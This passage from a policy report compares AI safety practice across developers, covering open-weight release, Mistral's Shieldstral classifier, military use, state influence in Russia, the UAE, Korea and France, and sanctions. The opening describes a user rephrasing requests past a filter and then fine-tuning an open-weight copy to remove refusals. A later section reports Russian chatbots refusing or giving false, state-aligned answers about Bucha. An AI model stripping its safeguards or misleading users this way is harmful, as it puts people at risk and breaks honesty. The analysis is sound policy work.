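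Any of these steps could have failed. The filter might have missed the last request, and he can open another account under a false name. But each attempt takes time and leaves evidence, and the developer can use his failed attempts to improve the filter.

He then downloads the same model under the MIT licence. It still refuses at first, so he trains it further on examples of an assistant obeying every request. If the developer also published a base version, as Sber did with GigaChat 4, he can start from that instead. His copy has no filter because he didn't install one, and he can try as many wordings as he likes without anyone noticing. The program may still not work, since the model's abilities haven't changed, but the only remaining obstacles are the model's limits, his own skill and the cost of the computers.

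Someone who commits a crime using an open-weight model released under the MIT licence does not breach the licence, because it allows any use. The same act would breach Naver's terms, which might help Naver in a lawsuit after the police had caught the person. Under either licence, the police would have to find the person without the developer's records.

### Shieldstral

Mistral has released a tool that lets other companies replace some of the missing filters. *Introducing Shieldstral* (Mistral AI, 4 August 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter classifier that judges text and images and has open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence.

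Older classifiers usually have a fixed, built-in list of harms, so a company with different rules has to retrain them. With Shieldstral, the company running the service writes its policy as a question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" It then adds an instruction about the context and how strict to be, followed by the content to judge. A forum for security researchers and a mental-health app can therefore use the same classifier with different rules.

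Shieldstral answers yes or no and gives a score between 0 and 1. It calculates the score from the raw values, *a* and *b*, that it assigns to "yes" and "no":

score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.5, the score is about 0.82. A children's app might block everything above 0.3, while a research tool might set the limit at 0.9 and let this item through.

To teach its Shieldstral classifier fine distinctions, Mistral had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one policy but not a very similar one. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) gives the example of two nearly identical texts about ransomware, one explaining how to write and deploy it and the other how it behaves, so that a defender can detect it. Shieldstral should flag only the first as malware instructions.

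In Mistral's tests, Shieldstral averaged 84.9% on text safety and 83.8% on images, matching or beating open classifiers up to seven times its size. These are good results for such a small model, but a busy service would still have many errors. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and a classifier judges 85% of each kind correctly. It would catch 850 harmful messages and wrongly flag 149,850 harmless ones. Raising the score needed to flag a message would reduce the false alarms but let more harmful messages through. Mistral says it is still working to cover more languages and longer documents.

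Shieldstral runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a company that can afford to run a large model can easily afford to filter it. The main limit is that filtering is voluntary, so a careful hospital will use Shieldstral but an extortionist won't. Whoever runs it also writes the question, so a government could use it to find criticism of its president as easily as threats of violence.

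### For and against open weights

The best argument for open weights is the control they give customers. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can keep its patient records there, and the supplier can't change the model overnight. heise online's *Mistral AI* reports that Medium 3.5 is an open model that needs only four graphics processors, and that Mistral aims it at customers who value European data sovereignty, low cost and self-hosting above the highest benchmark scores.

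But a hospital can have most of this control without the developer releasing the weights publicly. Mistral has terms for customers who run its products on their own infrastructure (Mistral AI, 2026), and Cohere also sells private installations. Under such a contract, the developer at least knows who has its model.

Independence from foreign suppliers is a stronger reason to publish weights. A private contract can end if the supplier goes bankrupt or its government orders it to stop, whereas anyone who downloaded AI21 Labs' Jamba models can keep running them even though the company has stopped developing them. The objection is that this independence is temporary, because a ministry that depends on Mistral's weights still needs Mistral or somebody else to make the next version.

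Open weights also allow outside scrutiny, and government institutes used them to test Mistral Large in ten languages. Critics of open release argue that this scrutiny comes too late if it finds something dangerous. Outsiders can test a closed model before release, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, while the developer can still change its plans. Testing before release is better for preventing harm, but the developer usually decides who gets early access and can exclude its harshest critics.

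The main argument against publishing weights is that nobody can recall them. Suppose a researcher finds that a released model can guide a beginner through a difficult step in growing a pathogen. The developer of a closed model can block those answers the same day, but the developer of an open model can only publish a safer version, which dangerous users have no reason to switch to.

Supporters of open weights reply that withholding one model achieves little when better ones are already available. This argument is reasonable for Mistral Large 4's general abilities, since several Chinese open models are stronger. It is less convincing for hacking, where Mistral itself ranks Large 4 among the world's best. A model's abilities can also grow after release as people build better tools around it.

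Opponents also point out that users can remove an open model's safeguards. The usual reply is that people get round the safeguards on closed models too, but the developer of a closed model can then repair the filter and close the account. A better reply is that developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model learns less of it. This could help with biology, where a developer can identify many of the most sensitive papers. It is much harder with hacking, because a model that can fix software also knows a good deal about how to break it.

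On balance, open release is reasonable for a model that has passed a serious evaluation for dangerous capabilities, though the case for it weakens as models improve. G42's framework similarly requires any model that crosses one of its thresholds to stay closed. A licence can't replace such a rule, because it applies only after the weights are released.

### Military customers

Mistral is the only one of the six developers whose policy mentions military use. Defence brings in 10 to 15% of its revenue, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026), and its customers include the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told AFP that Mistral's agent platform was useful in military headquarters and for tactical coordination on the battlefield. AFP adds that the company's smaller models could go into drones and other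 weapons.

The policy permits this because it does not cover products that run on a customer's own infrastructure. *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that France's three-year agreement with Mistral provides for secure installations, such as on-premises ones. Mistral's November 2025 policy also lists "military and warfare" under illegal activities, so the company could argue that it never prohibited lawful military work. The rule applies more clearly to people who ask Mistral's chatbot about warfare, such as history students, than to an army.

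Mensch doesn't think Mistral should set such limits for armies. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he told AFP, arguing that a defence ministry has much more legitimacy to make them. Anthropic took the opposite view when it tried to stop the American government from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Asked about the Pope's comments on military AI, Mensch told reporters that Europe faces threatening adversaries and needs its own capabilities, according to RTÉ.

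He has a point about legitimacy, since French voters can remove their government but not Mistral's management. But he accepts that Mistral is responsible for choosing whom it works with, and a company that can turn down a customer can also refuse a particular use. Open weights make such refusals less effective, because an army that Mistral would never sell to can download its models.

In the same interview, Mensch dismissed the idea of advanced AI running amok, saying that Mistral always deploys its models "in environments where we can unplug them". Five months later the company published Large 4's weights, which let other people run copies that they can switch off but Mistral can't.

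Mistral told AFP that it was also working on a cybersecurity product for companies. In South Korea, Naver is building a defensive cybersecurity model alongside LG's offensive one. In June 2026, its cloud company, Naver Cloud, presented a 4-billion-parameter model for defence that can analyse drone footage and satellite images on closed networks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Unveils Lightweight Omnimodal Model Specialized for Defense* (2026). Naver Cloud hopes to have AI agents in every area of defence by 2030. The uses it lists include spotting hazards in barracks, recognising military equipment and analysing battlefield maps, according to DigitalToday's *Naver Cloud unveils lightweight omnimodal model optimized for defense*. A month later, it agreed to develop command-and-control systems with a research centre at Korea University, according to OECD's *Naver Cloud and Korea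 University Partner to Develop Military AI Systems* (2026).

Naver's 2025 licence has no rule on military use, and its current safety framework has no category for it. The closest category is the physical safety of "members of society". This would presumably cover people on a school bus that a model mistakes for an armoured vehicle, but Naver hasn't explained how it would assess that risk or who would have to approve the target.

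Cohere doesn't name military use either, but it forbids activities in which the use or failure of its services could reasonably be expected to cause death. That would rule out choosing targets, but a separate exemption for back-office work would let a defence ministry summarise documents. Sber releases GigaChat 4 under the MIT licence, which has no such limits, so the Russian and Ukrainian armies may both use it on the same terms.

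## How ties to the state affect safety practice

Different ties to the state give a government different kinds of influence over a developer, but people who call a developer "close to the state" often don't distinguish between them. Mistral's chief executive thinks a defence ministry should decide how to use the models it buys. The Russian government has a closer tie to Sber, because it owns half of the bank's shares plus one.

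A state can have four roles in relation to a developer. As an owner, it chooses the developer's managers and can dismiss them. As a customer, it can refuse to buy a model that lacks something it wants. As a funder, it can attach conditions to money, data or computing power. As a regulator, it makes rules for all developers and can punish those that break them.

Suppose a health ministry doesn't want chatbots to recommend antibiotics for colds. If the state owns a developer, it can tell the chief executive. If it is a customer, it can write the rule into its hospitals' contract, and if it funds the developer, it can withhold next year's processors. Each of these affects one developer, whereas regulation can change every chatbot in the country, provided that the regulator can check the answers and companies fear the penalty.

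| Developer | State as owner | State as customer or funder | What the regulator asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sber | Majority owner | Support for "sovereign" models, planned for 2027 | Legality and traditional values, from March 2027 |
| Yandex | No majority stake | Support for "national" models, planned for 2027 | The same as for Sber |
| G42 | National security adviser is chairman; a state fund holds shares | Works for public bodies | No known law on general-purpose models |
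| TII | Part of the Abu Dhabi government | Public money | No known law on general-purpose models |
| LG | None | Korea's sovereign AI programme | The AI Basic Act |
| Mistral | Small stake through a public bank | The French armed forces | The EU AI Act |

### Two arguments about the same power

Critics of state-tied developers argue roughly as follows:

1. A government in any of these roles can change what a developer's models do.
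2. Governments want things from AI that can conflict with users' safety, such as political control, military strength and prestige.
3. When the two conflict, the developer obeys the government, which can dismiss its managers, cut off its money or prosecute its staff.
4. So a state-tied developer serves the state's aims before its users' safety.

Supporters of a strong state role start from what companies do without one:

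1. Tests and safeguards cost a developer time and money, but if its model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will be people who never paid for it.
2. Competition therefore leads developers to spend too little on severe risk.
3. A government can make every competitor run the same tests, so that a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one.
4. A government wants to prevent such disasters, because it would have to deal with them.
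5. So a state can impose safety where the market would not.

Both sides think governments have power over developers, but they disagree about how governments use it. Both could be right, since a government might censor answers about a war and also forbid help with nerve gas, which a dictator has as much reason to fear as anyone else. The fourth step of the second argument is the weakest, because a government that fears an epidemic may still not ask for a test. It may not have thought of one, may believe its country's models are too weak to matter, or may be in a hurry to catch up. So it helps to look at what each government has asked for.

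### Russia's AI law

The Russian parliament passed the country's first AI law in July 2026, completing all three readings in two days, CNews reported. The law covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. In *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ*, the law firm Firm.One (2026) gives YandexGPT and GigaChat as examples, along with ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) describes the law's two categories of model, sovereign and national. The developer of a sovereign model must control every stage of its development and be able to repeat all of it, including the training. A national model may use foreign components with an open-source licence, as long as the Russian developer determines the model's essential characteristics. For both, the Russian state or Russian citizens must control more than half of the company's votes,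 and the data centres must be in Russia and belong to a Russian entity. The model must also pass a check that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

In June Antipov reported, citing unnamed sources, that Sber's model fitted the sovereign category and Yandex's fitted the national one. The report may be out of date, because Yandex released a model trained from scratch in September. Neither category requires state ownership.

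Under Russia's law on developing AI technologies, only models that qualify as sovereign or national can get state support, according to Firm.One. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the government may also reserve some uses for these models. The government plans to introduce them first in important parts of the country's critical infrastructure, Капранов (2026) reported in *Григоренко*, an article in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta.

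Most of these provisions are not yet in force.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| General part of the law, such as definitions and the powers of government bodies | In force since 1 September 2026 |
| Sovereign and national categories, with the values requirement | Due on 1 March 2027 |
| Developers' duties on safety measures, operating rules and documentation | Due on 1 March 2027 |
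| Digital ministry's rules for checking models | Draft, planned for 1 March 2027 |

Existing systems also have a transition period until September 2032, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). GigaChat 4 may be one of these systems.

In Russia, these duties apply only to developers of models with sovereign or national status, so a company can avoid them by not seeking that status. The Russian state therefore acts more like a funder than a regulator. Developers that seek the status must take measures to keep their models safe, set rules for using, updating and retiring them, and keep technical documentation. The rule about retiring a model would have little effect on GigaChat 4, whose weights are already public.

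The meaning of "safe" here is also unclear. The Russian word *bezopasnost* covers both safety and security. Pepeliaev Group writes that the documentation must be sufficient to assess whether the model is safe to use, while Denuo writes that it must allow an assessment of "information security". On Denuo's reading, Sber could meet the duty with the kind of work it already does on hijacked agents and poisoned data, without checking whether the model helps people make weapons. The law doesn't list required measures, so the meaning depends on later regulations.

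A Russian AI bill drafted in the spring of 2026 was closer to what supporters of state action have in mind. It would have required operators to test their AI systems for uses that could break Russian law, and federal security bodies would have formally checked a category of "trusted" models, according to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*. The government then cut the bill from 21 articles to 13 and dropped the trusted category. Neither Pepeliaev Group nor Denuo mentions a testing duty for operators in the law that passed. Firm.One notes that work continues on separate legislation about the safe use of AI, so the duty could return.

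The rewriting also shows that state-tied companies can push back against the state, which counts against the critics' picture of companies that simply obey. Antipov reports that the state-controlled oil company Rosneft, the mobile operator MegaFon and others objected to a rule that the privileged models be trained only on Russian data. They warned that such requirements would raise the cost of introducing AI by 20 to 40%, and the government removed the requirements.

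### What the state laboratory would test

On 27 November 2026 the digital ministry published draft regulations under the law for public discussion. The ministry said the regulations would make AI services safer for citizens and businesses, according to the news agency Prime's *Минцифры разработало документы о регулировании ИИ-моделей в России* (2026). The most important draft for safety would have the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, check models. TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) describes the procedure.

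A developer that wants the status would disclose its model's architecture and parameter count, confirm that its servers are in Russia, and give the institute unlimited access to the model's API. The institute would ask the model test questions and compare its answers with reference data, partly by using other AI models as graders. The money would come from the federal budget.

This system of outside testing is stronger than those in most countries, where testers usually depend on a developer's goodwill. With unlimited access, the Russian institute could ask a model about growing anthrax as well as about the war in Ukraine. The draft calls for checks on legality and values. The legality checks might catch some dangerous answers, since Russian law restricts instructions for making explosives, but they would measure the model's refusals and not its dangerous capabilities.

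Yandex helped design the values test. Meduza's *Yandex reportedly developed a test to measure AI's 'spiritual and moral values'* (2026), based on a report in the newspaper Kommersant, describes a working group's August discussion of Yandex's proposal. Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) wanted to keep the questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. This is a valid concern with any public benchmark. Business representatives answered that a secret test would be too complex and would slow them down. Under the November draft, the institute would update and publish the questions at most once a year, which gives companies much of what they wanted.

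The day before the ministry published its drafts, Vladimir Putin spoke at AI Journey, the conference where Sber released GigaChat 4. He argued that a model trained on foreign values would suggest those values to millions of people and give them a foreign "code of values", according to Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026). He concluded that Russia must control the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models itself. TV Rain quotes him as saying that the purpose was to keep foreign values from influencing society.

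Putin's stated reason for national control of model safety was political influence, and the ministry's draft fits that reason closely. A European official could also demand national control, but for a different reason: any government might want to check for itself that a model won't help attack its power stations.

Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026) reports that Boris Rapoport, a Kremlin official, told a congress of political consultants on 2 December that the state needs to build its preferred ideology into AI quickly. He also said that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models.

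### Political filtering in Russian models

A refusal can protect a user from harm or keep a political fact from them, often in the same words. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tests for the difference by removing the politics from a question and asking it again. For example, a tester could ask who killed the civilians in Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian soldiers killed hundreds of people in 2022, and then ask the same question about a massacre in a less sensitive war. If the model refuses only the first question, violence alone did not trigger the refusal.

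Russian chatbots have avoided questions about the war in Ukraine for years. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of Russia's Presidential Human Rights Council, complained that Yandex's Alice and a rival assistant from VKontakte wouldn't answer questions about Bucha or the status of Donetsk and Luhansk, while ChatGPT would. Alexander Krainov, who leads AI development at Yandex, hinted in reply that a "wrong" answer could lead to criminal prosecution, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian chatbots slammed for dodging Ukraine war questions* (2024).

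*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) is a broader comparison of how models from several countries answer questions about political figures in different languages. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and their refusal rates in Russian were very high. Some refusals were canned text. The study sometimes counted an answer as a refusal when the model said it didn't know the person, so not every refusal was censorship. Google's Gemini, with its safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, so a company can also decide to avoid politics without a government order.

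In a study published in January 2026, Policy Genome's founder, Ihor Samokhodskyi, put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six AI models in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Two evaluators independently scored the 126 answers, according to the Lithuanian outlet Respublica. In Russian, Alice endorsed the Kremlin's version in six of its seven answers, including the claim that the Bucha massacre was staged. In English, it refused to answer six of the seven questions.

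Seven questions is a small sample, so one different answer would have moved the result by 14 percentage points. Samokhodskyi also has a strong view of the matter. In The Kyiv Independent, he calls Russia's use of AI a "cognitive weapon" and discloses that the EU funded his research. Still, the questions were about well-documented events, and six false answers out of seven are hard to attribute to chance.

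Samokhodskyi's results seem to conflict with the 2025 study. He found no refusals from Alice in Russian, as Respublica reports in another article, while the earlier researchers found that YandexGPT refused most in Russian. The studies covered different subjects, and Alice is a consumer product with its own filters around the model. Yandex may also have changed its approach. Alice refused to discuss Bucha in 2024 but was repeating the official story by the time of Samokhodskyi's study. The change would be for the worse, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere.

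Respublica adds that the researchers filmed Alice writing an accurate answer to a question about Bucha and then refusing the question. This suggests that the model had learned the facts and that a separate filter withheld them, as Goloburda and colleagues also suspected.

The 2025 study found the same pattern of political filtering in Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT, although the state is the majority owner of Sber but not of Yandex. Krainov attributed the filtering to fear of prosecution, a risk every company in Russia faces. So the state seems to influence political answers mainly through its laws rather than through ownership. The comparison isn't perfect, because Samokhodskyi didn't test GigaChat, and no large company in Russia is fully independent of the Kremlin.

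European developers filter political material too. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde removed Russian state propaganda from its model's training data, partly by blocking websites on a list from Latvia's media regulator. Tilde did this because Russian law suppresses alternatives to the state's view, so that view dominates Russian-language web pages on the topics the propaganda covers. Tilde's filter is more open to scrutiny than Yandex's, although both countries arguably let an official body decide what a model learns. Tilde explains its filter in public, and critics can check the claims it removes against other sources, while Yandex users see only a refusal or a false answer.

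### Two state-linked developers in Abu Dhabi

G42 has close ties to the UAE's rulers. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser and a brother of the president. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, holds shares in the company, and Microsoft bought a minority stake for $1.5 billion in 2024. TII is even closer to the state, because it is part of the Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body.

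G42 and TII both promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework. G42 published a detailed one, which is more than the critics would expect, but TII apparently did not. The same government backs both, so state ownership can't explain the difference.

TII's record also fits poorly with the argument, made by supporters of state action, that competition causes weak safety work. As a public research institute, TII has little need to beat rivals to a sale. It is free to test slowly and publish everything, and it had time to write a safety framework, but it has not written one. G42, which has to win over foreign partners and American chip licensing officials, has.

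G42's framework also doesn't resolve the hardest case for a state-tied company, which is a dangerous request from its own government. The framework is meant to stop thieves and dangerous users. If the country's security services asked G42 for a model that doesn't refuse to write cyberattacks, the four executives on the governance board would have to turn down institutions that the company's chairman oversees. Nothing G42 has published suggests that they could. An independent board member with the right to speak publicly would help, but G42 hasn't promised one.

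### Korea's sovereign AI programme

South Korea's government has a great deal of influence over the largest models of LG and SK Telecom, although it owns neither company. Its sovereign AI programme gives selected teams processors, data and other support, and regularly drops the teams that do worst. LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage remained in the programme after the August 2026 round.

A funder in this position could easily impose safety conditions. The science ministry could refuse the next batch of processors to any team that hadn't let the national safety institute test its model before release. It would need no new law, fines or court case. This is close to an ideal case for the argument that a state can secure safety measures that market pressure doesn't produce.

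The government has used its power mostly for purposes other than safety. Its August scoring covered benchmarks, expert opinions and user opinions, but not safety as such. If two teams' models were otherwise equal, but one was far better at guiding a beginner through an attack on a water company, both teams would get the same score unless an expert noticed the difference and marked the model down for it. The model that helps more with hacking might even score higher on a programming benchmark.

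The programme has been much stricter about independence than about safety. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver's team after it emerged that the model's image-processing component used weights from Alibaba. No comparable rule existed for a model that gave dangerous advice. When officials wrote down what they were paying for, they named performance and independence, but not safety. The ministry may well consider safety in private or through its experts, and the AI Basic Act sets separate duties for the largest models. LG also reports safety results alongside its main benchmarks, which it may do partly to impress the judges.

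### France and the Paris Call

The French state supports Mistral but does not control it. The public investment bank Bpifrance has invested in the company, the armed forces are a customer, and President Emmanuel Macron has urged people to use its chatbot.

This support has affected safety rules. In late 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in proposing that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding duties. Mistral, whose advisers included the former French digital minister Cédric O, had lobbied for lighter rules. The three governments mostly failed. The episode fits the critics' argument, because France put the growth of a national champion ahead of stricter rules. But it also shows a company influencing a state, which their argument leaves out.

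On the other hand, state authorities, possibly not French ones, helped red-team Large 4 during its preview. Still, this is the best evidence from any of these countries that officials examined a model's dangerous abilities before release. Governments with armed forces and networks to protect have their own reasons to learn what such a model can do. If a government customer asked for the test, its interest as a buyer did more for safety than Korea's published selection criteria.

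Macron's government now also advocates safety commitments. On 9 November 2026, eleven days after Mistral released Large 4's weights, it published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). In it, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. The text cites the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork.

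Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

It is unclear whether Mistral was one of the ten. Its signature would be welcome but would change little, because by June 2026 the company apparently still hadn't kept its more specific promise at Seoul to produce a safety framework. Its absence would be more informative, since it would mean that the French president couldn't persuade his country's leading AI company to sign a fairly undemanding text. Either way, France could do more for safety by asking Mistral for the framework than by obtaining another signature.

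### Which role predicts which practice

| Role of the state | Practice it seems to predict | Evidence | Case that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Political answers | Sber and Yandex have different owners but similar refusals | Gemini also avoids political figures |
| Customer | Room for military use | Mistral exempts installations on a customer's own machines from its usage policy | Cohere forbids uses that could foreseeably kill people, whoever the customer is |
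| Funder | Independence from foreign components | Korea dropped Naver's team over Alibaba's weights | Russia's "national" models may contain foreign components |
| Owner | Very little that is visible from outside | G42 has a detailed framework and TII has none | Sber's owner can give orders in private |

The link between regulation and political filtering is the best supported of these, because it rests on measured behaviour and a comparison within one country. The evidence on funders and customers comes from one or two cases each. The weak result for ownership may understate its effect, because an owner can phone a chief executive and leave no public record.

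None of the state's four roles reliably predicts whether a developer works on severe risk. Russia has designed a test with unlimited access to models, but wants to use it to assess their values. Korea controls the processors but scores developers on performance. One developer in the UAE has written down what it would do about biological weapons, while another apparently hasn't. Mistral faces the most specific duties on severe risk, imposed by the EU, which doesn't own Mistral, buy its models for an army or need it to succeed as much as the French government does.

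The distance between a government and the developer it checks may matter as much as any single role the government plays. A government that promotes a developer and also checks its safety has a reason to go easy on it. In Russia, a state institute would check GigaChat, the flagship model of a state-owned bank, after the president had appeared at that bank's conference. Even an honest institute would find it hard to fail the model under those conditions. France and the European Commission have a milder form of the same problem, because the Commission also wants Europe to have a strong AI company.

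A state can still impose safety practices on a developer it supports, but it has to ask for them explicitly. Russia's test will be an early opportunity to do so. If the institute's first published questions include requests for help with pathogens or attacks on power stations, supporters of state action will have a real example to cite, even though Russia also censors its chatbots.

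## How sanctions and export controls affect safety practice

Foreign governments also influence AI developers by restricting what they can buy and who may work with them. Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with particular people, companies or industries. Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to particular places or buyers. For example, an American may not sell even a desk to a bank under full sanctions. The American can sell desks to a country that is only under export controls for advanced chips, but needs a licence to sell the chips there.

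### Which rules apply to whom

Sber is under the strictest rules. In April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the U.S. Treasury (2022) announced full blocking sanctions on the bank and 42 subsidiaries, including its technology company. The sanctions also cover any other company at least half-owned by Sber. Americans may not provide Sber with money, goods or services, or accept any from it, unless they have a licence or an exemption applies. An American laboratory therefore can't test GigaChat 4 for Sber, even for free.

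Yandex, which builds Alice AI, faces fewer restrictions and appears to have avoided American, British and EU sanctions so far. Britain sanctioned its banking arm in June 2026, according to Reuters' *UK places sanctions on Russian 'shadow' ships and Yandex Bank* (2026), and the EU did the same in July, according to Meduza's *Ozon, Yandex, and Wildberries banks caught in the EU’s largest sanctions sweep* (2026). The reasons in the UK government's *List of Russia sanctions targets, 16 June 2026* (2026) concern finance and the war, not AI. These sanctions pass from an owner to its subsidiaries, so they do not automatically cover the bank's parent.

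Both companies have trouble buying chips. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia in 2022. That June, Taiwan banned exports of nearly all modern processors to Russia, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. More than 300,000 Russian-designed processors, some unfinished, were stuck in Taiwan. Chinese factories were unwilling to take over the work because they feared secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned country or company. Russian companies can still get graphics processors through intermediaries, but at a higher price and without reliable supply.

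Although the United Arab Emirates is not under comparable sanctions, American companies have needed a licence since 2023 to send the most advanced AI chips there, mainly because the US government feared that the chips or access to them would reach China.

### How Yandex left its Dutch parent

Until 2024 Yandex belonged to Yandex N.V., a Dutch company listed on Nasdaq. The EU sanctioned its co-founder, Arkady Volozh, in 2022, and he resigned as chief executive. He criticised the war in Ukraine in 2023, and the EU lifted the sanctions in March 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *EU Lifts Sanctions on Yandex Co-Founder Volozh* (2024).

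By then Yandex N.V. had agreed to sell its Russian business for about $5.4 billion. That business accounted for more than 95% of the group's revenue, assets and employees, according to Value the Markets' *Tech company Yandex is selling Russian operations for $5 billion*. The sellers chose buyers who weren't under Western sanctions, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Parent Company Fully Divests From Russia* (2024). One buyer was a fund controlled by the oil company Lukoil, which the United States sanctioned the following year. The Kremlin's spokesman welcomed the deal because Russian managers would remain the main owners.

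The Dutch company Yandex N.V. (YNV) sold its last 28% stake in its Russia-based businesses in July 2024 and kept 1,300 employees, according to Nebius' *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses* (2024). It also kept Toloka, which pays people around the world to label data and grade AI models' answers. Developers need such workers to test models in many languages.

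The sale itself took few people away from the Russian company, which had lost far more earlier. Thousands of Yandex employees left Russia after the invasion, according to Obozrevatel's *EU lifts sanctions against Russian billionaire* (2024). Many had reasons other than sanctions, such as opposition to the war or fear of conscription. Nobody seems to have published how many of those who left worked on language model safety, so the effect on that work is unknown.

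The separation also changed who could hold Yandex to account for what it disclosed. As a Nasdaq-listed company, Yandex N.V. had to describe its main business risks in annual reports to the American securities regulator, and investors could sue if it misled them. The Russian company now reports under Russian rules. Reports to investors rarely include results from safety tests, such as whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, but the change still meant losing oversight by a foreign regulator that could punish false statements.

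Yandex wasn't very open before the war either. According to BHRC's *Yandex*, a human rights organisation's profile of the company, Ranking Digital Rights gave it 32 out of 100 in 2019 and 28 in 2020 for what it disclosed about free expression and privacy. The profile also lists a separate index of digital inclusion, in which Yandex's score rose from 40 in 2021 to 50 in 2023. Neither index covers severe risk, but the low disclosure scores came before the 2022 sanctions, so the sanctions can't explain them.

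### How sanctions could weaken safety work

A shortage of computing power may explain the lack of published tests. Russia's imports of AI chips in 2024 were 84% below their pre-war level, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026). The figure leaves out some shipments through third countries. In May 2026 Sber said it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat.

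The Russia Program concludes that Russian companies can adapt existing models but can't train large ones from scratch. This now looks too pessimistic, since Yandex released an 80-billion-parameter model in September that it says it trained from scratch. Testing also takes far less computing power than training. GigaChat 4 uses about 41 billion parameters for each token, so it needs roughly 80 billion operations to produce one. If Sber asked it 10,000 questions about pathogens and hacking, ten times each, and the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, the test would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. If Sber trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, which is a guess, the training took 60,000 times as much.

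Thorough evaluations take more computing power than simpler ones because testers also train the model further and let it work on long tasks. A company with enough processors to train GigaChat 4 has enough to test it, but scarcity could still hurt safety work if managers give all the processors to product teams.

Losing staff may be a bigger problem. The Atlantic Council says that scientific emigration and cuts to civilian research have weakened Russia's research base. Good evaluations need virologists and security specialists as well as programmers. Russia still has many virologists and security specialists, so emigration could make evaluations slower or worse but probably hasn't left Sber and Yandex without people who can run them.

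Sanctions most clearly affect safety practice by limiting outside help. METR and SaferAI helped G42 write its safety framework. METR is American, so it would probably need a US government licence to do the same for Sber, a Russian company. SaferAI is based in France, and EU law restricts consulting for companies established in Russia, which could prevent it from advising Sber or Yandex. A Russian company that wanted specialists to check its framework for missing thresholds before publication would have to find them in Russia or in a country without such rules.

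Russian developers can still use what these organisations publish. METR's template for companies behind the frontier is free to read, and a Russian company could fill it in without asking permission. Outsiders can also download GigaChat 4 and test it without dealing with Sber. Goloburda and colleagues, most of them in Abu Dhabi, tested YandexGPT three years into the war.

Sanctions probably also kept the Russian companies out of the Seoul summit. Britain, which co-hosted it with South Korea, had frozen Sber's assets two years earlier and was unlikely to invite the bank to sign a joint pledge. It is not publicly known whether Sber or Yandex wanted to sign. Atlantic Council's *Russia's Digital Tech Isolationism* (2024) calls technological isolation "both a reality and a desired goal for Moscow", so the Russian government may not have wanted them to sign either. The EU's Code of Practice is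 mainly useful to developers that do business in Europe, so Sber has little reason to sign it.

Fear of attack helps explain what the Russian companies publish. Hackers attacked Russian businesses heavily after the invasion of Ukraine, while Microsoft, Oracle and SAP suspended deliveries and support. A bank in that position would naturally assign its specialists to defence, and Sber's threat model reflects this priority. The war caused most of the attacks, but sanctions made them harder to deal with. Russian officials also worry about what foreign models might learn. The entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov warned a presidential council in December 2025 that officials who used Western models would leak state secrets, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*.

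Finally, sanctions encourage companies to build on other developers' weights. T-Bank, a large Russian bank, based its models on Alibaba's Qwen and says this saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch. The Russia Program says some models from Yandex and Sber reportedly began the same way. A company that does this has to test the finished model itself, because the original developer's results are for the model before it was modified. But the savings also appeal to developers that aren't under sanctions, such as MBZUAI and G42, which built K2 Think on Qwen.

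### What G42 promised in return for chips

G42 was in a very different position because it wanted advanced American chips and Washington was willing to let it buy them on conditions. The company had Chinese equipment in its data centres and investments in Chinese technology companies. American officials worried that China could use those ties to obtain the chips or access them remotely.

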